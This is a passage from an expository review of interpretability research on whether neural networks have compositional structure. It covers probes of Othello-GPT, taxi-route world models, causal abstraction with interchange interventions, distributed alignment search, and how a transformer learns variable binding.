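The edits are some evidence that the network has 64 variables, each with the value "mine", "yours" or "empty", since researchers can change one square and get the moves that fit a board with only that square changed. But a probe tests only for the labels that researchers choose. A non-linear probe can read the 64 squares when they are labelled by colour, and a linear probe can read them when they are labelled by owner. These can't both be the network's basic variables, and the case for the owner labels is that they are simpler to read and edit.

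The network also encodes information that such a list leaves out. Nanda and colleagues could decode which discs the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for a square, the network mostly predicted moves as if the flip hadn't happened, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. Someone who knew the current board wouldn't need this information to find the legal moves.

In other games, a model may represent the board in units other than single squares. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a transformer trained on Sudoku, whose rules concern groups of cells. The model's internal states are organized by those groups, whereas Othello-GPT has one feature per cell.

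Even if squares are the right unit, the network might represent the same value differently on each square. Three possible states for each of 64 squares make 192 directions. If the direction for "mine on C3" has nothing in common with the one for "mine on D3", the network has 192 separate features, much like the atomic John-as-agent and John-as-patient that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) uses a probe based on Smolensky's scheme to look for shared parts. The probe learned a role vector for each square and a filler vector for each of the three values, and decoded the board from their combinations. With 52 numbers per square and two per value, it was 99 percent accurate and had little more than half as many adjustable weights as the 192 separate directions.

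The probe's success can't show that the network reuses fillers or any other parts, because a probe can do as well on vectors that have no parts in common. Lee and colleagues gave every combination of square and value its own random vector, represented each board as the sum of 64 such vectors, and trained a probe of the same kind on the result. This probe was also 99 percent accurate.

There is better evidence of structure among the squares. In the probe trained on Othello-GPT, squares that are close together on the board tend to have similar vectors. The distances between rows and between columns explain 54 percent of the variation in similarity, compared with 24 percent for the random code. This evidence concerns the squares, which are the roles, and leaves open whether "mine" has a common code across them. Edits based on the factored probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several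 squares at once, but Lee and colleagues tried a range of edit strengths for each test case, which makes success easier. Interchange interventions, which copy a state from a run on another input, need no such tuning. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself represents the board in this factored form.

### Many local rules

A person can update an Othello board after each move by looking from the new disc along each of the eight directions and flipping any unbroken line of opposing discs that ends in a disc of the player's own colour. Othello-GPT can't do this move by move because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, that would take as many layers as the game has moves, and the network has eight. It has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves in some other way.

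In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues found that many of OthelloGPT's units follow rules about small parts of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe one of these units in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. The rule is useful but sometimes wrong. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved and C4 to the opponent, the move flips neither, but the unit still shifts the record of C4 towards the player who moved. Other units then have to correct the error.

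Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the unit's activity from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the layer they focus on, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units.

They also switched off the units that responded to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move to H3 legal. Outside the middle of the board, this reduced the probability of the move to less than 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8 percent of the positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific, as the local account predicts, but rare, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues mention one candidate, circuits found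 in 2025 that carry changes of ownership forward from move to move and don't follow such rules.

Local units are compatible with a general procedure. Othello-GPT keeps the whole board in one activation vector and has no built-in way to apply the same weights to different squares, so even a perfectly general method would need a separate copy for each line on the board. If those copies match, a single short rule describes them all, and shifting a pattern by one square should activate a unit with the same rule, shifted to match. Otherwise, the rules will vary from place to place, and mistakes should cluster where the rules are poor. The unit for A4 suggests that the copies don't match, because its rule omits a condition that matters and doesn't carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

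A sharper test would remove from the training data every game in which a move to A4 flips discs along a given line, and then check whether the network handles such a flip. A network that learns each line separately should fail, just as Marcus's network failed to copy a final 1. Li and colleagues removed one opening, which was a much easier test because the remaining games still contained flips along every line.

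Othello-GPT represents the board even though it uses local rules to compute it. Units that update the board write to the same directions that other units read to predict moves, which is why editing those directions changes the predictions. The model may therefore combine a fairly orderly representation with a patchwork of local rules that operate on it. This would meet only half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirements, since they wanted general operations as well as constituents.

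### Taxi routes and detours

Keyon Vafa and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model can predict well and still have an incoherent picture of the world. They trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns. The best of these models made legal turns 99 percent of the time, but the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes contained many roads that don't exist. Forcing the taxi off its route also made the model much less likely to complete a valid trip. They also compared two routes to the same intersection. A model that tracks the taxi's location should accept the same continuations after both, but this one often didn't.

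Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same model and found an accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the activation vectors from rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average. The resulting directions identified the taxi's location at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of intersections.

The model also used these directions. Beckmann and colleagues took cases in which the taxi was one move from its destination, subtracted the direction for its actual intersection, and added the direction for another intersection next to the same destination. The model then chose the correct turn for the new location in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 8 percent when they used random intersections. Directions from a trained linear probe worked in at most 59 percent of cases, although the probe could read the location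 almost as accurately. The direction that best separates two states is not necessarily the one that later layers respond to.

If the map is good, the failures must have another cause. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions. On long rides, while the taxi is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the direction for a different one can become the most active. The model may then make a turn that would be legal at that other intersection but is illegal at the taxi's actual location. The third condition requires this kind of error, and here it occurs without anyone editing the state. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout each ride, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. Success under detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, so many of those failures remain.

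They also reexamined the two-route test. In all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, both routes led to a state that encoded the right intersection. The difficulty seems to have been in the continuations themselves.

This rescues only one of the models. The others learned from shortest routes, some with added noise, and not from random walks.

| Training routes | Intersections decoded reliably | Rides with no illegal turn | Success under detours |
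|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with noise | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

Vafa and colleagues seem right about the first two networks. Yet even these encode the destination's rough direction and use it to steer, so a network can have some of the parts it needs and lack others.

Othello shows a similar contrast. As Cao and colleagues recount, Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello-GPT trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones also makes most of its games invalid. The version trained on random games treats equivalent openings alike. Random play and random walks probably reach the same position by many more paths, so tracking the position is more useful than learning common sequences.

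### Variables that go unused

In the taxi model the right state was sometimes too weak, but a network can also contain the right variables and not use them. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to predict numbers determined by a few hidden variables. The researchers could decode these variables from the network's activations. The network did well on tasks like those in its training but failed on tasks that combined the variables in new ways. It succeeded on the new combinations only when the researchers added a hypernetwork, a network that sets the weights of another, and gave it the decoded variables as an explicit input.

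A probe on this network would have suggested that it had the kind of parts that systematic behaviour needs. According to Beckmann and colleagues, Michael Lepori and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that language models could learn new representations from the text they were given but sometimes failed to use them when a task required it.

Harding's version of the second condition concerns whether a system uses the information to perform a particular task. *Representation in large language models* objects that a general account should not make representation relative to a task. For studying trained networks, though, this relativity seems useful, because an edit that changes a network's output on familiar inputs doesn't show whether the network would rely on the same state for new inputs. Li and colleagues' impossible boards are valuable because they test this directly.

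## Matching a network to an algorithm: causal abstraction and the equality task

Editing Othello-GPT's internal record of one square changes the moves it predicts, so the network uses that record. But the edit doesn't show which algorithm the network follows. To claim that a network follows a particular algorithm, one has to match its internal states to the algorithm's variables and check that changing a state affects the network in the way that changing the matching variable affects the algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction makes this precise.

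### Comparing two pairs

Much of the work on causal abstraction uses the hierarchical equality task, which is to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, equal or unequal. The answer is yes for two circles followed by two stars. It is also yes for a circle and a star followed by a square and a moon, because both pairs are unequal. The answer is no for two circles followed by a square and a moon. The psychologist David Premack introduced the task in 1983, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). Humans and chimpanzees can do it, and some researchers have argued that it requires a symbolic architecture.

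The obvious algorithm has three steps:

1. B₁ is "yes" if the first pair is equal.
2. B₂ is "yes" if the second pair is equal.
3. The answer, C, is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

This algorithm is a causal model, which consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism that computes each variable's value from other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value and lets the rest of the model run as usual. If we fix B₂ at "yes", for example, C depends only on the first pair. An interchange intervention runs the model on one input, the base, but fixes the variable at the value it takes when the model runs on another input, the source.

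A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its units, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and simple functions that set each unit's activity. We can therefore make the same swap in the algorithm and the network and compare their outputs.

### Swapping hidden units

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network small enough to check by hand. Its objects are the digits 0 and 1, so an input consists of four digits, x₁ to x₄. The first hidden layer has two pairs of units:

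- The first pair computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁).
- The second pair computes max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃).

If two digits are equal, both units in their pair are 0. If they differ, one of the units is 1. Let d be the sum of the first pair of units and e the sum of the second. The next layer computes max(0, d − e), max(0, e − d), d and e. The output is max(0, |d − e| − 0.99d − 0.99e), where 0 means "yes" and any positive number means "no".

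To compare the network with the algorithm, we need an alignment, which assigns part of the network to each variable. Here it assigns the first pair of hidden units to B₁ and the second pair to B₂. We also need an alignment map to translate activity into values, which translates a pair of units as "yes" if they have the same activity and "no" otherwise. The table shows what happens with 1110 as the base and 1000 as the source.

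| Run | First hidden pair | Second hidden pair | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1110 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Source, 1000 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with the source's first hidden pair | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes |

The swap produces "yes", as the algorithm predicts, although neither input gets that answer by itself. In the base, B₁ is "yes" and B₂ is "no". The swap replaces B₁ with the source's value, "no", so the two agree. The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for each variable. All of them give the predicted answer, because the later units depend on the hidden pairs only through d and e.

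Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the general condition. Let N be the network, A the algorithm and τ the alignment map. A is an abstraction of N if, for every input x and every permitted intervention i,

τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x)).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both must give the same result.

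Trained networks rarely meet this condition perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure is ordinary accuracy.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is one measure of approximate abstraction. In the general definition, a researcher chooses how to measure a mismatch, which interventions to test and how to combine the results. For example, suppose we approximate addition by rounding both numbers down to a multiple of ten before adding them. The result is ten lower than the true sum rounded down whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits. The approximation therefore looks better if we average the errors, which gives 4.5, than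 if we take the largest, which is 10.

### One system, two algorithms

Another system has different intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair is equal, as B₁ does. D₂ computes the final answer in a single step from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. No other variable depends on D₁. Intuitively, this system doesn't follow the three-step algorithm, because it never uses a separate comparison of either pair.

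Geiger, Harding and Icard show that it still fits the three-step algorithm if we redescribe its variables. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be "yes" exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree. B₂ then correctly records whether the second pair is equal. For the input 1110, D₁ is "yes" and D₂ is "no", so B₂ is "no". To change B₁ to "no" without changing B₂, we must set D₁ to "no" and D₂ to "yes", so that they still disagree. The output becomes "yes", which matches the three-step algorithm. The same method works for every swap, so the same system fits two algorithms.

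The redescription loses no information, because we can work out D₁ and D₂ from B₁ and B₂. But only changes to D₂ affect the output. For Othello-GPT's board, simplicity was a reason to prefer the labels "mine" and "yours" to "black" and "white". Simplicity helps less here unless we know the system's natural parts, because B₂ is a combination of D₁ and D₂, just as D₂ is a combination of B₁ and B₂.

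*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, found this kind of non-uniqueness in neural networks. Several algorithms could match the same network, and a single algorithm could match different subspaces of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that more than one alignment map can exist between a given network and a given algorithm.

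### Finding the right directions

In trained networks, variables seldom correspond to separate groups of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "and". It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

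The network outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only for the input 11, where the sum is 1.88. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then checks whether both are 1.

With 01 as the base and 11 as the source, swapping the first variable should give "yes". If we assign that variable to h₁, the swap changes h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. The sum is then 1.54 and the network outputs "no", so the swap fails even though the network computes "and" perfectly.

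The hidden layer has rotated the two inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden vector back, its coordinates are x₁ and x₂ again. Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.60, 1.28) when we rotate it forward, and the network outputs "yes". The hidden layer does contain both variables, but each is spread over both units, like the names in Smolensky's sentence vectors.

Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. A researcher chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions to give each variable. The search then repeats these steps:

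1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both activation vectors.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for one or more variables with the source's.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce any mismatch.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version that allows invertible functions other than rotations and reserves some dimensions for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

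Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the search to a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality, with each object represented by a random list of numbers. The network was perfectly accurate, even on objects it had never seen, whereas Marcus's network couldn't copy a 1 into a position that had always held a 0. One likely reason for the difference is that, with random lists, every input unit takes many values during training. The table gives interchange-intervention accuracy for a network with 16 units per layer, where chance is about 0.50 because the task is yes-or-no.

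| Variables in the proposed algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both equalities, aligned with whole units | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The last row comes from an exhaustive search over groups of neighbouring units, which clearly missed something that the rotation found. Accuracy falls in the later layers, as expected if these layers merge the two equalities into the final answer. The 0.90 is slightly puzzling because a perfect alignment for both equalities should contain one for the first, but gradient descent probably didn't find it.

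These figures are the best of three runs, and they measure accuracy on the swaps used to fit the rotation. They therefore show that a suitable rotation exists for those swaps, but not that it would work for others.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also checked whether the subspace for the first equality was just storing the objects. They searched inside it for a smaller subspace that held the first object's identity, but accuracy stayed at chance. The subspace seems to encode the equality relation without encoding the objects themselves.

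The same check gave a different result for BERT, trained further to judge whether one sentence entails another. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", but "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't entail that they are not playing instruments. The proposed algorithm finds the relation between the two words that differ and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". This algorithm reached an accuracy of 1.00 in layer 9. But the subspace for the relation split into smaller subspaces for the words themselves, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored "taxi" and "car" separately, and later layers could work out the relation. A perfect score for a variable doesn't show that the network has already computed it.

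Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude that the equality network truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm. The evidence for separate variables is good, but the algorithm also applies a single operation, equality, to both pairs. A network could compare the first pair with one set of weights and the second pair with an unrelated set, and still pass every swap. The hand-built network has a separate copy of the comparison for each pair. Swaps test what depends on B₁ and B₂, not whether the network computes both in the same way. This gap matters for Fodor and Pylyshyn's question because they wanted rules that apply to any expression of the right form.

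### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation is a fairly restricted kind of alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, a network matches every algorithm for the task it solves. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. **Countable inputs.** It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with all finite strings of text.
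2. **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activation vectors in every layer.
3. **Reachable answers.** In every layer, for each possible answer, some activation vector makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. **Enough room.** The network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
5. **Correct behaviour.** The network solves the task.

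The proof constructs the alignment map one layer at a time. Suppose a layer has three coordinates: one for B₁, one for B₂, and one spare. We can give the activation vector for input 1 the coordinates (1, 1, 1), the vector for input 2 the coordinates (2, 2, 2), and so on. Different inputs have different vectors, and no two vectors get the same coordinates. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can look up the correct value of B₁ from the first coordinate and of B₂ from the second.

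If we swap B₁ from input 2 into input 1, we get (2, 1, 1). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activation vector it stands for. The algorithm specifies the answer after this swap, and the third assumption guarantees that some vector produces it. Uncountably many vectors do, because a small enough change to one of them doesn't change the answer. There are only countably many possible swaps, so we can assign each one its own unused vector, and every swap then produces the predicted answer.

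The alignment map is a list in the sense of the earlier examples. It has an entry for every possible swap, and its builder used the algorithm to fill in the answers. The network supplies distinct vectors for different inputs and a way to produce each answer, but it doesn't need to contain anything like B₁ or B₂.

The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained small invertible neural networks as flexible maps. On hierarchical equality, rotations gave the familiar drop in accuracy in the third layer, while the flexible maps were nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher who used rotations would conclude that the separate equalities disappear by layer 3, which the results from the flexible maps don't support.

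They also tried networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The most flexible map still reached over 80 percent on held-out swaps. The theorem doesn't apply to these networks, because it assumes that the network solves the task, but the explanation is probably similar. When the base and source differ, the map determines which vector the network receives after the swap, so the map can supply much of the answer.

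Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights, on indirect object identification. In this task, a model has to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the larger models learned the task, but flexible maps reached 100 percent accuracy on models of every size with random weights. The 410-million model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer flexible map was nearly perfect from the start of training.

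None of the maps tested could align the equality network with an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, although further experiments suggested that the network did contain this information. So while flexible maps can produce false matches in practice, they are much less powerful than the unlimited maps in the theorem.

### Rocks and programs

Philosophers met a similar problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a naive view of computation, almost any object runs almost any program. For example, a rock that warms up in the morning passes through a series of different physical states. If a program goes through states A, B and A, we can label the rock's first three states A, B and A, and on the naive view the rock has then run the program.

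Chalmers replied that a program's state usually has several components. An object runs the program only if it has a separate part for each component and these parts would affect one another as the program requires, even in situations that never arise. The labels on the rock don't guarantee this. Nothing suggests that if one part of the rock had been in a different state, the other parts would have changed as the program requires.

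Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the new theorem is stronger than the old arguments. Interchange interventions test situations that don't normally arise, and every variable has its own coordinate, so the match seems to meet Chalmers's requirements. But it meets them only because the alignment map determines what counts as a part, so Chalmers's answer needs a further condition on how one may divide a system into parts.

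Geiger, Harding and Icard are still inclined to accept that all these networks implement all these algorithms, in a minimal sense. The map gives real control, since anyone who had it could change B₁ and get the predicted effect. They add that a true claim of implementation may explain very little. Their position is consistent, but it means that implementing a compositional algorithm in the minimal sense isn't enough to show that a network has compositional structure.

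### Which maps should count

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The construction in the proof isn't linear, so the theorem no longer applies. Linear maps are also a reasonable choice because each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and can easily use information stored along a direction. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

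But some networks store variables in other ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe 2024 work in which Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences. These networks used a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position in the sequence. A search limited to linear maps would miss this structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model as of 2025, though some features of language models need more than one dimension.

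Linear maps can also match an algorithm to a network that has not learned it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran their search on random networks with 16 input numbers. Accuracy stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small but rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Sutter and colleagues likewise found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

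Another remedy is to test whether an alignment predicts anything new. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by following the three-step algorithm, the child should also solve it with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. A map that works only as a list of known swaps supports no such prediction. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to train the map for indirect object identification and another to test it, accuracy was low. More encouragingly, Jing Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that variables located with linear maps helped predict how a language model would handle new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

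Testing a map on held-out swaps is necessary but not enough. The flexible maps passed this test on random networks, even though held-out swaps in the equality task contain new objects, because every object is a random list of numbers. A map powerful enough to learn equality can apply it to new objects without relying on the network to compute it. A better test would hold out whole kinds of swaps. For example, the map could be fitted by swapping B₁ and B₂ separately, then tested by replacing both at once from different sources.

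A third possibility is to require separate parts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a system can agree with an algorithm under every intervention even if there is no answer to where each variable is. The stricter notion of constructive abstraction assigns each variable its own block of the network. If the blocks must be made of actual units, this excludes both the theorem's map and the system in which nothing reads D₁. But it also excludes the "and" network, whose only peculiarity is a rotation. If the blocks can be made of new coordinates, the requirement excludes very little, since the theorem's map gives every variable a separate coordinate. Separate linear subspaces, which distributed alignment search already uses, are a sensible compromise.

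Even with these restrictions, researchers need to compare the trained network with an untrained one, as they did with the probes on Othello-GPT. If a given kind of map reaches 100 percent on the trained network but stays near chance on the untrained one, training must have produced the difference. A score of 100 percent on both would be evidence of the map's flexibility rather than of anything the network learned.

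### Changing the output by another route

Even with a linear map, a swap can succeed and still give the wrong idea of what the network normally does. According to Sutter and colleagues, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that changing a subspace may affect behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended feature.

A layer with two units shows how this could happen. Suppose the first unit is 1 when a pair is equal and −1 when it isn't, but no later unit reads it. The second unit is always 0 on ordinary inputs, though later units would respond if it became active. Neither unit therefore carries information about equality to the output. Suppose the base input is an unequal pair, with activations (−1, 0), and the source input is an equal pair, with activations (1, 0). Replacing the base's component along the direction (1, 1) with the source's gives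 (0, 1). The second unit is now active, so the output may change as the algorithm predicts, even though the network never uses this route on ordinary inputs.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how one defines causality. Frederik Hytting Jørgensen and colleagues made a similar point about causality in 2025. They seem right that the swap controls the output. That may be enough for someone who only wants to steer a network. But a claim about compositional structure concerns how the network handles ordinary inputs, and the state (0, 1) never occurs on them. It would help to check whether each direction in the subspace varies on ordinary inputs and affects the output by itself. In the example, neither unit passes both checks.

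### Finding where an abstraction fails

An intermediate score is hard to interpret because it can come from random errors or from a systematic mistake in the proposed algorithm. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, distinguish these possibilities by grouping inputs according to which swaps succeed. They connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then search for large groups with at least 98 percent of the possible connections. To check that the groups aren't an accident of the sample, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

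They tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, after training it to evaluate the formula "(p and q) or r". Their first hypothesis, that a location in layer 7 held the final answer, had an interchange-intervention accuracy of about 78 percent. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "p and q" was true. Swaps usually succeeded within a group but often failed between groups, which suggested that the location held only r.

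The score fits this explanation. Suppose a swap replaces r but leaves "p and q" as it was in the base. It gives the wrong answer only if r is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "p and q". Since p, q and r were each true half the time, this happens in 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16 of cases. The expected accuracy is therefore about 81 percent, close to the observed 78. So the swap probably replaced a fairly clean record of r rather than a noisy record of the answer.

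Li, Tan and colleagues then repeated the procedure for "p and q" and found separate variables for its parts. Their results indicate that the model computes "(p and q) or r" rather than the equivalent formula "(p or r) and (q or r)". The two formulas give the same answer for every input, so no behavioural test could have distinguished them. Researchers can therefore use causal abstraction to learn about trained networks, provided that they restrict the maps. However, they can only test the alternatives they propose, and so far they have mostly studied one variable at a time.

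Another experiment examined facts about cities in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier alignment method had found a subspace that was supposed to represent the language spoken in a city, but its interchange-intervention accuracy on new cases was 14.3 percent. The new method found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities within which accuracy was about 98 percent, while accuracy was low for the remaining cities. Li, Tan and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general.

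Even the 98 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. If the base and the source are both English-speaking cities, the answer should stay English after the swap, so a subspace with no influence on the answer would pass too. To show that language is a variable with replaceable values, the swaps have to change the answer, for example from English to Spanish, and most swaps between languages failed.

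## Following variable assignments: a transformer trained on small programs

Swapping the equality network's internal states could not show whether it uses one comparison for both pairs. A computer's handling of variables is the standard example of an operation that works on any content. If a program contains the lines "b = 8" and "q = b", the computer stores 8 at b's memory address, and it uses the same procedure to look up every variable, whatever its value. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) studied whether a transformer could learn such a procedure from examples alone.

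### Vectors as memory

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which here are single characters, and keeps a vector for each one. The vector starts as a code for the character. Each layer adds to it, so what early layers add stays available to later layers unless a later layer cancels it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Two kinds of component add to the stream: feed-forward networks, which work on each token's vector separately, and attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives each earlier token a score that depends on both tokens' vectors, then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 5, 1 and 1 become weights of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. The head adds information from the earlier tokens in proportion to these weights, so here nearly all of it comes from the first token.

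Because the scores depend on content, the residual stream can work as an addressable memory. Suppose the vector for the 8 in "b = 8" holds the number 8 in one subspace and the name b in another. At the b in "q = b", a head can give that vector a high score because it carries the name b, and copy its number. The name is the address and the number the stored value. The same head could do this for any name and any number.

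### Sixteen assignments and a query

Wu and colleagues' programs each have 17 lines. The first 16 assign a digit or an earlier variable to a letter, and the last is a query for the value of one letter. If the program contains "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", a query about z takes three steps, from z to q, then to b, then to 8. Queries take one, two, three or four steps, in equal proportions.

The remaining lines are distractors, which form separate chains or branch off the relevant one. In early experiments with simpler programs, networks learned shortcuts such as choosing the number at the start of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made long distractor chains common. Their generator picks a chain to extend with probability proportional to the cube of its length, so a three-line chain is 27 times as likely to grow as a one-line chain.

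The transformer had 12 layers, eight heads per layer and 37.8 million weights, and was trained only on 450,000 programs. It gave the right answer for more than 99.9 percent of 49,000 programs it had not seen.

### From b = 8 to the answer

To trace the answer through the network, Wu and colleagues ran each program a second time with a different number at the start of the chain, such as "b = 3" in place of "b = 8". They then copied the vector for one token at one layer from the second run into the first. If this interchange intervention changed the answer from 8 to 3, the vector carried the number.

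In the example, the vectors that pass this test lie along the chain. The number starts at the 8 and appears at later links in successively later layers, roughly layers 6 to 10. Copying the output of single heads showed which heads move the number. In the table, "head 6.5" means head 5 in layer 6.

| Movement of the number | Main heads |
|---|---|
| From the 8 in "b = 8" to the b in "q = b" | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
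| On to the q in "z = q", then to the z in the query | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| From the query to the final colon, where the network answers | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and the third step. This is modest evidence that the network represents different links of the chain in the same way, because one head can serve both steps only if names and numbers are encoded where its weights read them. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so a network that takes successive steps in successive layers needs several copies of the lookup, which limits how much sharing one could find.

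The network also represents variable names and numbers separately. Wu and colleagues took the vectors for the right-hand sides of assignments, as they enter layer 6, and reduced them to 256 main directions of variation. Linear classifiers then picked out the ten directions that best predict the number and the 26 that best predict the variable's name. Swapping only the ten number directions between two programs had the predicted effect in 92.17 percent of cases, and swapping only the 26 name directions in 87.08 percent. Flexible alignment maps can produce such successes on their own, but this is less of a concern here because the directions are linear and the classifiers chose them for predicting names and numbers, without any fitting to make the swaps succeed.

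Smolensky's scheme binds a filler to its role by multiplication, whereas this network seems to bind a name to a number just by holding both in the same token's vector. The name and the number can each change without the other, as the definition of a variable requires.

Unlike Othello-GPT, which keeps its whole board in one place, the network does not appear to keep a full table of variables in one place. Linear probes on the vector at the end of each line recovered the complete state of the program at most 8.9 percent of the time, and the values of assigned variables about 31 percent of the time. This is consistent with the memory account, since each binding can stay with its own line until a later line uses it. But a researcher who looked only for a table, and only with probes, would have concluded that the network doesn't track variables.

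### A shortcut that survives

The network learned this in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, its accuracy was about 12 percent because it had learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56 percent and stayed there until about step 14,000. In this phase the network mostly answered with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, and its accuracy passed 90 percent when the answer was on line 1. This often works because long chains tend to start early in the program. In the third phase, overall accuracy rose above 99 percent, wherever the answer was. Five further runs from other random starting points went through the same phases.

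*Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such plateaus. Training adjusts a head's score for a token in proportion to the weight the head already gives that token. If a head scores some common surface feature five points above the variable it needs, the variable's weight is below 1 percent, so the learning signal is faint. The head can learn quickly only when its preference for the surface feature weakens. In a small transformer Zhao and Du trained on assignments and sums, attention did move from punctuation to variables as accuracy rose sharply. They did not study Wu and colleagues' network, whose plateau may have other causes.

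The trained network learns the general method but still has the shortcut. When a program needs two or more steps and its answer is on line 1, the number still goes straight to the final colon in one of the first layers, without passing along the chain. Interventions on this route succeed more than 80 percent of the time throughout training, while the direct route for line 2 fades.
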